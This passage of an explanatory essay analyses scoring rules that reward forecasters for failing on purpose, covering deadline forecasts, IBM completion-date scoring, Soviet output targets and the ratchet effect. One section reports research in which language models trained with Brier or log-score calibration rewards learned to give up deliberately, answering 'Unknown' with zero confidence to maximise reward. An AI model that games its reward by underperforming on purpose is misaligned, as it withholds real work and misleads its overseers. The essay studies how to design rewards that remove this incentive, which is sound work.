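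*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* avoids assuming that forecasters are risk-neutral by rewarding them with a chance of being selected, which they all want to maximize. This addresses the risk in the score but not the analyst's risk on the document itself.

People may also misjudge or distort the probabilities. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* considers someone who knows the true chances but overweights or underweights them when making decisions. Under a proper rule, this person reports the distorted weights. If the analyst treated 0.8 as though it were 0.7, she would report 0.7, and she would start to prefer failing at a weight of about 14 instead of 25. She may also not have a single probability in mind, although classical scoring rules assume she does, as *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) points out. If she knows only that trying would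 give her between a 0.6 and a 0.9 chance, her threshold lies between about 8 and 56, and at w = 20 she can't tell whether she should work.

Planning ahead requires her to predict what she will do on Thursday. The University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (2026) describes research in which people in the best-fitting model act as if their future self might occasionally make mistakes, although that self almost never does. They also undervalue future payoffs. With both features, the model explained the behavior of roughly 90% of participants.

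This would distort the analyst's forecast more than her choice. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that she will do the opposite of whatever she plans. She will report 0.72 instead of 0.8 if she plans to try, and 0.08 instead of 0 if she plans to idle. Her threshold is still 25, because the expected slips shrink both the gain from trying and the extra Brier loss by a fifth. But if she never slips, the forecasts she makes when she plans to try will be too low.

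People's preferences also change when they have to do the work immediately, which is a more serious problem. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) had 100 participants choose over seven weeks how many tedious transcription tasks to do, either immediately or later. Participants chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate. Augenblick and Rabin estimate that people give later consequences about 83% of the weight of immediate ones, and find little sign that participants foresaw this.

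At that rate, the analyst in the original example would still work, because 83% of an expected 8 is 6.64, well above an effort of 4. But suppose the job takes an effort of 7. On Monday it looks worthwhile, since 8 exceeds 7. On Thursday the effort is immediate but the benefit is still delayed, so she compares 6.64 with 7 and gives up. If she didn't foresee this, her forecast of 0.8 was sincere but wrong. Oka and colleagues' proof fails here because her preferences change between making the forecast on Monday and acting on Thursday.

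In this case a modest score would help her. Once she has forecast 0.8, trying also reduces her expected Brier penalty by 0.48w, and any w above about 0.9 would keep her working. If she knew about her weakness, she could use the forecast to commit herself to the job.

*Learning about One's Self* (Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann, 2019) tested whether people do this. In the study, 187 participants predicted whether they would complete at least 20 of 40 screens of a dull task, such as counting zeroes in a table. For the second of two work dates, the average participant initially put the chance at 61.4%, then lowered it to 53.7% after some experience. Only 43.6% completed at least 20 screens. To check whether participants were giving high figures to motivate themselves, Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann collected the predictions and then randomly varied whether those predictions would affect payment. Participants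 did not put in more effort when their predictions affected payment.

This is evidence against the idea that people use forecasts to commit themselves, but weaker evidence against the model. If the payment worked like a Brier loss, it should have encouraged people who gave high forecasts and discouraged those who gave low ones, and the two effects would partly cancel in the average. Analyzing the two groups separately would test the model better.

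The same problem makes it hard to measure how people forecast their own behavior. In *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, Acland and Levy studied how often people expected to go to the gym. They note that any reward for a truthful prediction is also a reward for changing the behavior, and write that "there is no accepted solution to this problem". Instead, they asked participants how much they would pay for a coupon worth between $1 and $7 for each day they attended in a given week, and how often they would go if they had it. The coupons raised attendance, and more valuable coupons raised it more, but participants still predicted between 2 and 5.5 times as many visits as they made. If people are that far off, mistakes about themselves probably distort their forecasts much more than any attempt to game a score.

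### The same trade-off in language models

In the most direct test of the threshold, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to answer questions and state their confidence in each answer (*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*). In one family of rewards, the model received 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus w times the Brier loss on its stated confidence. This is the analyst's problem with V = 1 and no penalty for effort, so the model gains from trying to answer only if its chance of being correct, q, is greater than 1 − 1/w. It therefore always gains from trying at w = 1, but at w = 2 it gains only on questions it has a better than even chance of getting right. On the rest, it does best to give a wrong answer with a confidence of zero.

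The table shows how often one of these models, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, answered correctly after training on different sets of questions. "Brier loss only" means the training gave no separate reward for correct answers.

| Questions | Reward for correct answers only | w = 1 | w = 2 | Brier loss only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, hard | 32% | 31% | 32% | 0% |
| DeepMath-103K, hard | 42% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
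| HotpotQA | 66% | 65% | 65% | 0% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, easy | 63% | 63% | 53% | 0% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, hard | 21% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

When the score was its only reward, the model learned to fail every time, as the theory predicts. Some of its responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. At w = 1, it did about as well as a model trained only to be correct. This fits a proof in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) that, at this weight, the answer most likely to be right always has the highest expected reward.

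The results at w = 2 are mixed. On HotpotQA-Modified, a set of reading questions with some of the source passages removed, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, roughly as predicted. The model should have given up on many of the hard BigMath questions but didn't. On DeepMath-103K it gave up on every question, including the easy ones, 53% of which it could otherwise answer.

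One possible explanation is that a model in training, like the gloomy analyst, can get stuck in the worse of two self-consistent plans. At w = 2, once the model states a confidence near zero, wrong answers earn more than right ones. The model then has a reason to answer wrongly, and doing so makes its low confidence accurate. At w = 1 the two earn the same. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) identifies this tie as a possible weakness of the w = 1 reward and tries a weight of one third, at which a right answer always earns more than a wrong one. Tan and colleagues leave the question of exactly when a model will start failing on purpose to future work.

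## Scoring rules that do not reward failure

The manager can take away the analyst's reason to fail by paying her extra when she finishes. Let S(r, 1) be her payment if she reports r and finishes, and S(r, 0) her payment if she reports r and misses the deadline. The rule never pays her to fail if

S(r, 1) ≥ S(r, 0) for every report r.

The condition must hold even for unlikely reports, because the analyst chooses what to report. A rule that rewards success more than failure after a report of 0.8 does not prevent deliberate failure if she can report 0 instead and be rewarded for failing.

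### How large the bonus must be

Suppose the manager pays her minus her Brier loss, plus a bonus k if she finishes. After a report of r she gets k − (1 − r)² for finishing and −r² for missing, so finishing pays more by

k + 2r − 1.

This difference is smallest at r = 0, where it equals k − 1, so the condition holds at every report only if k is at least 1. The bonus adds kq to her expected payment whatever she reports, so she still does best by honestly reporting q.

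With a smaller bonus of 0.5, she gains by failing after any report below 0.25. If she plans her report and her effort together, the problem is wider. An honest report gives her an expected payment of

kq − q(1 − q) = q² − (1 − k)q.

| Chance of finishing (q) | No bonus | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | −0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | −0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
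| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With a success bonus of k = 0.5, an analyst whose best effort gives her a 0.4 chance of success does better by predicting failure and making no effort. In general, she does better by failing on purpose if her best chance is below 1 − k, so a bonus of 0.9 still rewards deliberate failure when her best chance is below 0.1. With k = 1, her expected payment is q², where q is her chance of success, so increasing that chance always increases her expected payment.

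In the previous section, an analyst who gave the Brier loss a weight of 10 idled after reporting 0, because working was then worth −4 to her. A bonus of 10 for finishing, equal to the weight, adds 8 at her 0.8 chance of finishing. This raises the value of working to +4, which is what it would be if nobody scored her. After any higher report, working is worth more than +4. She may still idle if a job isn't worth the effort, but the score no longer discourages her from working.

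Tan and colleagues prove a general version of the condition for smooth rules. Under a proper rule, raising the report never lowers the payment for success and never raises the payment for failure. The payment for success minus the payment for failure is therefore smallest at the lowest report, so a designer only has to check the condition there.

They also show how to build such rules out of bets, starting from a quiz devised by Kalai and others. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), and no answer earns nothing. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 75%. The manager could offer the analyst many bets like this on her deadline, each with its own threshold t, and treat her report as accepting every bet with a threshold below it. By reporting q, she accepts all the bets that favor her and no others. Every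 bet also pays more for success than for failure, so the total does too.

If the stake on each bet is proportional to 1 − t, the bets can add up to the Brier rule with k = 1, which gives 2r − r² for success and −r² for failure. Tan and colleagues prove that every smooth proper rule that never rewards failure is a collection of such bets, plus fixed payments at least as high for success as for failure.

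### When many people can affect the result

Shi and colleagues call a mechanism *principal-aligned* if it gives no one an incentive to harm the principal. One of their examples is a prediction market on whether a terrorist attack will happen, which might encourage someone to carry one out. A principal-aligned rule must pay every forecaster, including one who predicted an attack, at least as much if no attack happens as if one does.

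Such a rule can still reward a correct warning. Suppose "success" means that no attack happens, and k = 1. A forecaster who gave a 10% chance of no attack scores 0.19 if there is none and −0.01 if there is one. A forecaster who gave a 90% chance of no attack scores 0.99 or −0.81. After an attack, the forecaster who warned of it scores 0.80 more than the other, but both would have scored higher without the attack.

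Shi and colleagues characterize all principal-aligned proper scoring rules. For two outcomes, the requirement is the condition above. With three or more outcomes, alignment is much more restrictive if the forecaster can bring about any mixture of them. Suppose the forecaster is an engineer whose product launch is worth 100 to her firm if it is on time, 60 if it is late and 0 if it is canceled. A launch that is sure to be late is worth as much to the firm, on average, as a 60% chance of an on-time launch and a 40% chance of cancellation. If she were paid more, on average, for one of these than for the other, she would choose it even when it was slightly worse for the firm. Her payment for a late launch must therefore lie exactly 60% of the way from her payment for cancellation to her payment for an on-time launch.

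The firm then loses some information. Whatever the engineer reports, her expected payment depends only on the launch's average value to the firm. The rule can reward her for estimating that value accurately, but it can't give her a strict incentive to reveal whether she expects a late launch or a gamble between success and cancellation with the same average value. Shi and colleagues find that more rules work when people's possible actions are restricted. For example, if the engineer could only make outcomes worse, it would be enough to pay her more for outcomes the firm prefers.

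Their other main result is that, with n people, any principal-aligned mechanism will in the worst case cost the principal on the order of n times as much as a mechanism without this protection.

A simple scheme shows where the extra cost can come from. A firm starts with a forecast of a 0.5 probability that a product will launch on time, and ten engineers revise it in turn. The firm pays each engineer for reducing the Brier loss relative to the previous forecast, or charges them for increasing it. The total payment is the first forecast's loss minus the last forecast's loss, because the losses of the forecasts in between cancel out. The first forecast's loss is 0.25 whether or not the launch is on time, so the firm never pays more than 0.25 in total, however many engineers take part.

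But an engineer who lowers the forecast from 0.9 to 0.5 gains 0.56 if the launch is late and loses 0.24 if it is on time, so she benefits from sabotage. If she lowers it from 1 to 0, the most extreme revision, a late launch pays her 2 more than an on-time one. The firm could remove every engineer's incentive to sabotage by promising each a bonus of 2 for an on-time launch, but for ten engineers that costs 20. The example doesn't rule out a cheaper design, though Shi and colleagues prove that under any design the worst-case overpayment grows at least in proportion to n, the number of forecasters. They find a similar overpayment when they limit people's actions or make the principal's preferences uncertain.

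*Joint Scoring Rules* makes forecasters compete for a fixed pot to stop them from steering the principal's decisions. The same approach could control the cost, but the most pessimistic engineer would still gain from a late launch.

### Forecasting a completion date

Firms often want to know when a job will be done as well as whether it will be. A natural rule is to penalize the squared difference between the predicted and actual number of days. If the prediction is ten days and the worker could finish in six, he receives a penalty of 16 for handing in the work on day six and none for waiting until day ten. The rule therefore discourages him from finishing early as well as late.

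Bacon and colleagues look for scoring rules that do not reward failure. In their model, a worker first tells his manager what he knows about a task. The manager then predicts how long it will take if the worker does his best, and the worker decides how fast to work. He can work slower than his best, but he can't claim that an unfinished task is complete. The firm scores both of them. It wants the worker to share his information and do his best, and the manager to report the expected time. It also wants the two of them together to have nothing to gain from a different arrangement.

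If the worker's score never rises with the time he takes, he does his best whatever the manager predicts. A score of twice the predicted days minus the actual days meets this condition, but it gives him a reason to hide good news from the manager, because a longer prediction raises his score. If the manager faces a quadratic penalty for prediction error, the two can also collude. Suppose both know that a task can be done in five days. If the manager predicts five and the worker takes five, the worker scores 10 − 5 = 5. If the manager predicts ten and the worker takes ten, the worker scores 20 − 10 = 10, and the manager still receives no penalty.

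Bacon and colleagues' theorem describes every smooth pair of scores that meets all four requirements. Let y be the predicted number of days and x the actual number. Each score must have the form

S = f(x) + G(y) + (x − y)G′(y),

where G is a convex curve and G′ is its slope. The part with G is a proper rule for the mean, which means that the best prediction is the expected time. The part with f depends only on the time taken, so it can't affect which prediction is best. It must fall steeply enough that, for every prediction, neither the worker's score nor the sum of the two scores ever rises with x. In the notation of the theorem, f′(x) + G′(y) must never be above zero for the worker, and the same must hold when the firm adds both people's terms together.

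In their simulations they use G(y) = y² and f(x) = C − 2Mx, where M is the longest time the task can take and C is a constant. The score is then

S = C − 2Mx + 2xy − y².

Each extra day lowers the worker's score by 2(M − y), which is never negative because the prediction y cannot exceed M. If the firm gives the manager the same score, their combined score also falls with each extra day, so they don't gain by colluding.

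Suppose M = 10 and C = 100, and that a task takes either four or eight days at full speed, with equal probability.

| Predicted days | Score after 4 days | Score after 8 days | Average score | Cost of each extra day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | −12 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 | 32 | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| 8 | 20 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected time is six days, and predicting six gives the best average score. If the task turns out to need only four days, the worker would lose 16 points under the new rule by waiting until day six, but would gain 4 under the plain quadratic penalty. Under the quadratic penalty, he could do better still by predicting eight days and always handing in the work on day eight, which would bring his penalty to zero. Under the new rule, that plan would earn him 4 points, compared with an average of 16 for an honest prediction and his best effort.

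The rule only has to avoid discouraging effort, because Bacon and colleagues assume that the worker is willing to do his best when he gains nothing by slowing down. If he dislikes the work, a penalty of 4 points a day may not be enough to keep him working. The firm can then make f steeper without affecting the predictions.

When a worker has many tasks, negative scores can make him prefer spending ten hours on a task that scores −2 to spending one hour on a task that scores −1, since he would spend the other nine hours collecting more negative scores. The firm can avoid this by raising C until no score is negative, which requires C = 200 in the example. But the worker then gains by splitting a job into pieces and collecting C for each. Two independent three-day pieces earn him C − 18 more than a single six-day job, even though splitting the job gives the firm no better information. Bacon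 and colleagues suggest keeping C low and paying a separate bonus when the whole task is complete, if the firm can tell a whole task from a piece of one.

Letting people update their predictions creates further problems. If the firm averages the scores of all their predictions, they can submit many just before finishing, when they are nearly certain. If it asks for predictions at fixed intervals, they may slow down to fit in another prediction. Bacon and colleagues leave this for future work.

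The research grew out of a scheme at IBM. From 2009, the company recorded managers' predictions for internal software tasks on "Blue Sheets", compared them with the actual completion times and recognized the top scorers. According to Bacon and colleagues, the scoring system had none of the four properties, and the data contained some evidence of collusion between workers and managers. Participants reported much of the data themselves, so it is hard to tell how common collusion was. The researchers planned to pilot a new system, but the paper has no results from it.

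### Paying a language model for correct answers

Damani and colleagues use the bonus condition to train language models that answer a question and state their confidence. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and the training makes highly rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives the model no reason to admit that it is guessing. Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier loss of the stated confidence. If the model has a chance q of being right and states q, its expected reward is

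q − q(1 − q) = q².

This is the analyst's payment with k = 1. If the model can choose between an answer that is 60% likely to be right and one that is 30% likely, its expected score is 0.36 for the first and 0.09 for the second. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so it never beats an honest attempt.

The logarithmic score doesn't work the same way, even though it is strictly proper. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the expected reward for a calibrated model is q + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

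| Chance of being right | Correctness minus Brier loss | Correctness plus log score | Deliberately wrong, confidence 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0 |

With the logarithmic score, giving up is better unless the chance of being right is above about 65%. A larger reward for correctness lowers this threshold but can't remove it, because at a confidence of r, a wrong answer's logarithmic score is higher than a right answer's by ln((1 − r)/r), which grows without limit as r approaches 0. Even with a reward of 5 for correctness, a model should give up on questions it has less than about a 2% chance of getting right.

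Damani and colleagues tested this on a simple guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The instructions also allowed it to answer −1 with zero confidence if it was very unsure. After training with the logarithmic score, it gave that answer on nearly every question, with 0% accuracy and perfect calibration. With the Brier loss, the model got 34.4% right and was still well calibrated. The experiment made giving up unusually easy, since the prompt described how to do it. A model they trained with the logarithmic score on the HotpotQA reading questions didn't give up, and its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version.

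In their main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions or 15,000 mathematics problems. They removed one of the two passages needed to answer from a third of the HotpotQA questions, and both from another third, to make many of the answers uncertain. The table compares the new reward with training for correctness alone. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

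| Training and test questions | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, minus Brier loss | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, minus Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, tested on mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, tested on five other sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

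Calibration improved a great deal with little loss of accuracy. But correctness-only training does not train a model to state its confidence, so it is an easy baseline to beat. Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to judge the correctness-only model's answers. The second model's calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on mathematics, equal or close to that of the combined reward. The advantage of the combined reward is that one model can both answer questions and estimate its confidence.

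Tan and colleagues also tested the logarithmic score on a smaller model. With a reward of 1 for correctness, accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified fell from 63% to 20% on the easy questions and from 21% to 2% on the hard ones. On DeepMath-103K, it fell to zero. When they cut the weight on the logarithmic score to about 0.19, accuracy did not collapse. At that weight, the rule rewards failure only when the model's confidence is below about 0.5%, and a designer can prevent this by not allowing the model to report confidence that low.

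They also tested a rule that gives a score of r for a right answer and r + ln(1 − r) for a wrong one. The penalty for a confident mistake has no limit, but the two scores are equal at r = 0 and a right answer scores higher at every other report. A rule with unlimited penalties can therefore meet the bonus condition, as long as those penalties fall on confident failures and not on unexpected successes. Training with this rule did about as well as correctness-only training on most of the question sets, but on the easy DeepMath problems it reached only 33% accuracy, compared with 53% for correctness-only training. Since the rule gives the model no reason to fail, the lower accuracy may come from difficulties in training.

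Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found a similar problem with Damani and colleagues' reward. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on AIME 2024, a competition exam. The model trained with the Brier loss got 32.8% right, while one trained only for correctness and asked to state its confidence got 40.0%. The gap was much smaller across all five of their mathematics tests, where the Brier model averaged 56.5% and the correctness-only model averaged 57.4%. The Brier model scored higher on three of the five. But the correctness-only model averaged 60.4% when the researchers read its confidence from its output probabilities instead of asking for it.

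Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict during training. An overconfident model has to lower its confidence to become calibrated. If its confident responses are also more often right, training that steers it away from them also steers it away from right answers. Their proof treats the model's current accuracy as a fixed target, so it leaves out reducing overconfidence by answering better. The proof also doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' theorem, which identifies the answers with the highest expected reward but doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

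Their solution is to reward the answer and the confidence figure separately. They reward the answer for being correct, and the confidence figure for matching a blend of whether that answer was right and how often the model was right over several attempts at the same question. This raised accuracy on AIME 2024 to 41.6% and average accuracy over the five tests to 60.8%, with a slightly lower calibration error than the combined reward.

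Damani and colleagues had tried a simpler separation on a model already trained to be correct. When they applied only the Brier loss to the whole response, accuracy fell to zero. When they applied it only to the part where the model assesses and states its confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%. This method needs no bonus, because the Brier loss doesn't directly reward any change in the answer. A manager can't separate the analyst's forecast from her work like this, but he can ask the colleague at the next desk for the forecast instead. The colleague can't delay the document, but knows less about it than she does.

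### What the principal must know and pay

The principal has to decide what counts as success before offering a bonus for it. The buyer of photographs in the earlier example didn't care whether the worker went out by day or night, so it didn't matter to him which one the rule rewarded. A manager who does care, but doesn't yet know which outcome he will prefer, would have to pay the same for both outcomes after every report to avoid rewarding failure. The analyst's expected payment would then not depend on q, so the rule would give her no strict incentive to report q honestly.

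Preferences can also change after the forecast. Suppose the weight on the Brier loss is $1,000, the bonus is also $1,000, and the analyst has reported 0.8. Finishing now pays her $1,600 more than not finishing. If the client cancels the order on Wednesday, she still has a $1,600 incentive to finish a document nobody wants. The manager could cancel the forecast too, but an analyst who is behind schedule may then try to persuade him that the document is unnecessary.

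The bonus also rewards only what the rule measures, so the analyst is paid for delivering the document by Friday even if the document is poor. Bacon and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that nobody can pass off an unfinished task as complete. In practice somebody has to check, and in the IBM scheme the participants assessed the quality of their own work.

Paying for accurate forecasts becomes expensive. Under the Brier loss, misreporting by 0.1 lowers the forecaster's expected pay by only 0.01 times the weight on the loss. If the manager wants that error to cost her $10, he needs a weight of $1,000, which requires a bonus of at least $1,000 if she has no other stake in finishing. With a 0.8 chance of success, she would expect to receive $640. He could recover this by charging her $640 in advance, much as McCarthy's contractor buys the business. But she would then gain $320 if she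 finished and lose $1,280 if she didn't, and few employees would accept that.

The larger stakes also affect what a cautious analyst reports. Under the plain Brier loss, she would move her report towards 0.5. With a bonus of k = 1, success pays 2r more than failure, so she still has a strong reason to finish the document. But the two payments are equal only at r = 0, so she can reduce her risk by giving the manager a figure below her true chance of finishing. If an extra dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to her after a missed deadline as after a success, she will report about 0.73 when her true chance is 0.8.

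## Estimates set low so that they can be met

People often forecast the amount they will produce, sell or earn, and not just whether they will succeed. Suppose a factory manager expects to make 100 tonnes of steel next year and tells the planners to count on 90. His estimate is low, in the sense that he chose a figure below his own expectation so that he could meet or beat it. (For costs and completion times, the same motive produces a high figure, such as ten days for a six-day job.)

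A forecaster who expects to produce 100 tonnes may estimate 90 to guard against a shortfall, which is sensible if the penalty for missing the target by a tonne is larger than the reward for beating it by a tonne. He may also worry that if he produces 100 tonnes, planners will probably ask for at least 100 the next year, which economists call the ratchet effect. Or he may want an easier year. Accountants call the gap between what a department could do and what its budget requires "budget slack". He may also want the result to look good, since 100 tonnes looks better against a target of 90 than against one of 105.

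People use the word "sandbagging" both for stating a low figure and for holding back results to match it. If the manager says 90 tonnes and makes 100, the planners have a bad forecast but get all the steel. Stopping the machines at 90 would make the forecast accurate, but they would get 10 tonnes less. He could also make all 100 tonnes and hide the extra 10. *Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) cites the supermarket company Kroger, which had to restate its results after it found that executives at its Ralphs stores had hidden money in various accounts in quarters when results beat the budget.

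### The Soviet bonus scheme

Under the older Soviet system, planners set a factory's target after consulting its manager, and his bonus depended on how far output was above or below that target. A lower target always meant a higher bonus, however much he expected the factory to produce. He therefore argued for the lowest figure the planners would believe, and they learned little from him about what the factory could do.

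A reform that began in 1971 let the manager choose his own target and paid him more for choosing a higher one. In 1976, Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model*, worked out how he should respond. The planners first propose a tentative target t₀ and a bonus B for meeting it. The manager then picks his own target t, and the planned bonus changes by β for each tonne of difference between t and t₀. At the end of the year, the planners add α for each tonne of output above t, or subtract γ for each tonne below it. If he makes x tonnes, his bonus is

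B + β(t − t₀) + α(x − t) if x is at least t,

B + β(t − t₀) − γ(t − x) if x is less than t.

The scheme needs α to be smaller than β, and β smaller than γ. Suppose α, β and γ are 1, 2 and 5, and B and t₀ are both 100. A manager who is sure he will make 100 tonnes does best to say so, because he gets 100 for forecasting 100 tonnes, 90 for forecasting 90 and 70 for forecasting 110.

Usually he isn't sure. If he raises his target by one tonne, he gains β straight away. If output turns out to be above the target, he loses α, because one tonne fewer counts as surplus, and so he is better off by β − α. If output falls short, he loses γ and is worse off by γ − β. Let F be the chance that output falls short. He should keep raising the target until the expected gain equals the expected loss:

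(1 − F)(β − α) = F(γ − β), which gives F = (β − α)/(γ − α).

With values of 1, 2 and 5, F is 1/4, so his best target is the 25th percentile of his own forecast, which he thinks he has a 75% chance of reaching. If he thinks any output between 80 and 120 tonnes is equally likely, his best target is 90 tonnes.

| Target (tonnes) | Chance of meeting it | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100% | 80 |
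| 90 | 75% | 85 |
| 100 | 50% | 80 |
| 110 | 25% | 65 |
| 120 | 0% | 40 |

This works because the bonus equals, apart from a constant, β for every tonne the manager makes minus a penalty for forecasting badly. The penalty is β − α for each tonne of output above the target and γ − β for each tonne below it. For completion dates, Bacon and colleagues also combined a payment for the result with a proper scoring rule. The rule here is proper for a percentile instead of the mean. An extra tonne always raises the bonus, by α above the target and by γ below it, so a manager who thinks only about this year never gains by holding back output.

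### Correcting for a low estimate

A manager who expects to produce 100 and sets a target of 90 need not mislead anyone. The planners chose α, β and γ, so they know which percentile of his forecast the target represents. If they also know roughly how uncertain his output is, they can work out what he expects.

They can also choose a different percentile. Raising α, lowering β or raising γ makes targets more cautious. Soviet guidelines required γ to be at least 30% above β and α at least 30% below it. With exactly 30% on each side, the manager's best target is the median, which the manager expects to miss half the time.

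Planners sometimes want a low estimate. They need targets mainly for coordination, since a shortage of a basic material can stop many other factories, while an unplanned surplus may be nearly worthless. Weitzman recommends setting β in proportion to the value of a tonne promised in advance, α to the value of an unexpected extra tonne, and γ to the harm done by an unexpected shortfall of one tonne. If a missing tonne does far more harm than a surplus tonne does good, the best target is well below the expected output, and a manager who gives a low estimate is giving the planners the figure they need.

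The correction is harder if the manager dislikes risk, because he will set his target below the 25th percentile, and the planners may not know how far below. If he can make up a shortfall by working harder, he will set it above the 25th percentile. Suppose he values the effort of making each extra tonne at 3. This is less than the penalty of 5, so he makes the effort whenever he would otherwise miss the target. Weitzman shows that this value then replaces γ in the formula, which raises the best target to the median, 100. This is the median of what he would have made with ordinary effort, but planners who noticed that he now meets his target every time might suspect that he was setting it low.

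Firms have used a similar scheme for salespeople. Chen (2005), in *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning*, analyzes a version that Gonik introduced at IBM in Brazil and described in 1978. Salespeople forecast sales in their own territories, and their pay depended on both the forecast and actual sales. Gonik reported that it worked well, but he was describing his own scheme, so his report is weaker evidence than a comparison with similar territories that kept the old system would be.

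In Chen's model, the firm can correct for the salesperson's caution. Sales depend on the state of the market, which only the salesperson sees, on effort, and on chance. The salesperson is risk averse, and their caution doesn't change with income. Chen proves that the best forecast equals the market's state plus the salesperson's effort plus a constant. The constant depends on the pay formula, the salesperson's caution and the amount of chance, but not on the market. A firm that knows these can subtract the constant and recover the state of the market exactly, then decide how much to produce.

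Another weakness of the scheme is that it induces the same effort in good and bad markets. Chen compares it with a menu of straight-line contracts, where a salesperson who sees a good market picks a higher commission and works harder. Across 81 numerical examples, the menu gave the firm about 4% more profit on average than Gonik's scheme, which gave about 4% more than offering everyone the same straight-line contract. These figures come from a model with two possible market conditions, so they are weak evidence of how large the differences would be in a real sales force.

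### How the ratchet undoes the scheme

So far the manager has looked only one year ahead. But if planners use his output to set later targets, a good year lowers his later earnings. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls this way of setting targets an almost universal feature of economic planning and models a firm that weighs higher rewards now against harder targets later.

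To see how much damage this can do, suppose in the steel example that for each extra tonne the manager makes this year, the planners raise next year's tentative target by 0.3 tonnes and leave the tentative bonus unchanged. He earns β = 2 for each tonne by which his own target exceeds the tentative one, so the increase lowers his bonus by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 in every year it lasts.

| Years the increase lasts | Later cost of one extra tonne | His best target (tonnes) | Average output (tonnes) |
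|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 90 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 88.4 | 87.5 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 82.5 | 82.4 |
| 4 | 2.4 | As low as the planners accept | The target or less |

At a later cost of 0.6, a tonne above the target is still worth making because it earns 1 now. At 1.2, the manager stops at his target, but he still wants a fairly high one because promising and delivering an extra tonne earns 2. At 2.4, even an extra tonne that he has promised loses money, so he goes back to arguing for the lowest target he can get, as under the old system. If the later cost rose above 5, he would gain by missing the target on purpose, a temptation Weitzman also notes for factories whose targets are too hard.

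The increase that lasts two years is perhaps the most worrying case for the planners. The manager's estimate falls by less than two tonnes, but output falls by an eighth. His forecasts also look more accurate, because he now hits the exact target about 79% of the time. Planners who judged the scheme by how closely results matched targets would conclude that it had improved.

To limit the problem, the reform fixed each year's tentative targets and coefficients at the start of a five-year plan. Weitzman thought this made the ratchet much less acute but didn't remove it, since good results could still lead to harder terms in the next plan. He also doubted that the planners would leave the terms alone, because the authorities had sometimes adjusted earlier schemes to reduce differences between factories' bonuses. In lecture slides, Grigoriadis says the scheme did not work in practice because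 planners would raise the next target, and he treats this as a general problem of committing to an incentive scheme. That fits the theory, but lecture slides are weak evidence for a claim about thousands of factories. Weitzman found the scheme's economic impact difficult to assess and mentioned reports that some factories had trouble understanding it.

A promise never to raise targets would also have drawbacks, because planners have good reason to expect more steel from a factory that installs better machines. They want to use everything they learn, including what the manager wants them to ignore.

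In experiments, people hold back when they expect an employer to use their results against them. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, had participants play a game over several periods in which firms could respond to high output by demanding more or cutting pay. They found substantial ratchet effects when there was no competition in the labor market, but competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favored the firms or the workers. A likely reason is that a firm that has to pay the going rate can't exploit what it has learned, and a worker who has shown she is productive can go elsewhere if her employer demands more. Soviet factory managers didn't have that option because there were no rival planners.

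The ratchet effect is harder to measure inside real firms. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, ask whether it weakens senior managers' incentives. They use a model to show that the tests in earlier research can find a ratchet effect where none exists, so some of the published evidence may overstate the problem.

### Paying people against a budget

Companies in market economies often pay managers in a way that resembles the older Soviet system. In the typical plan Jensen describes, a manager receives only a salary until performance reaches about 80% of the budget. She then gets a bonus that grows with performance up to a cap at about 120%. If she can sell 100 units, a budget of 100 would put her in the middle of the bonus range, but she would earn the maximum bonus if she persuaded her superiors to set the budget at 80.

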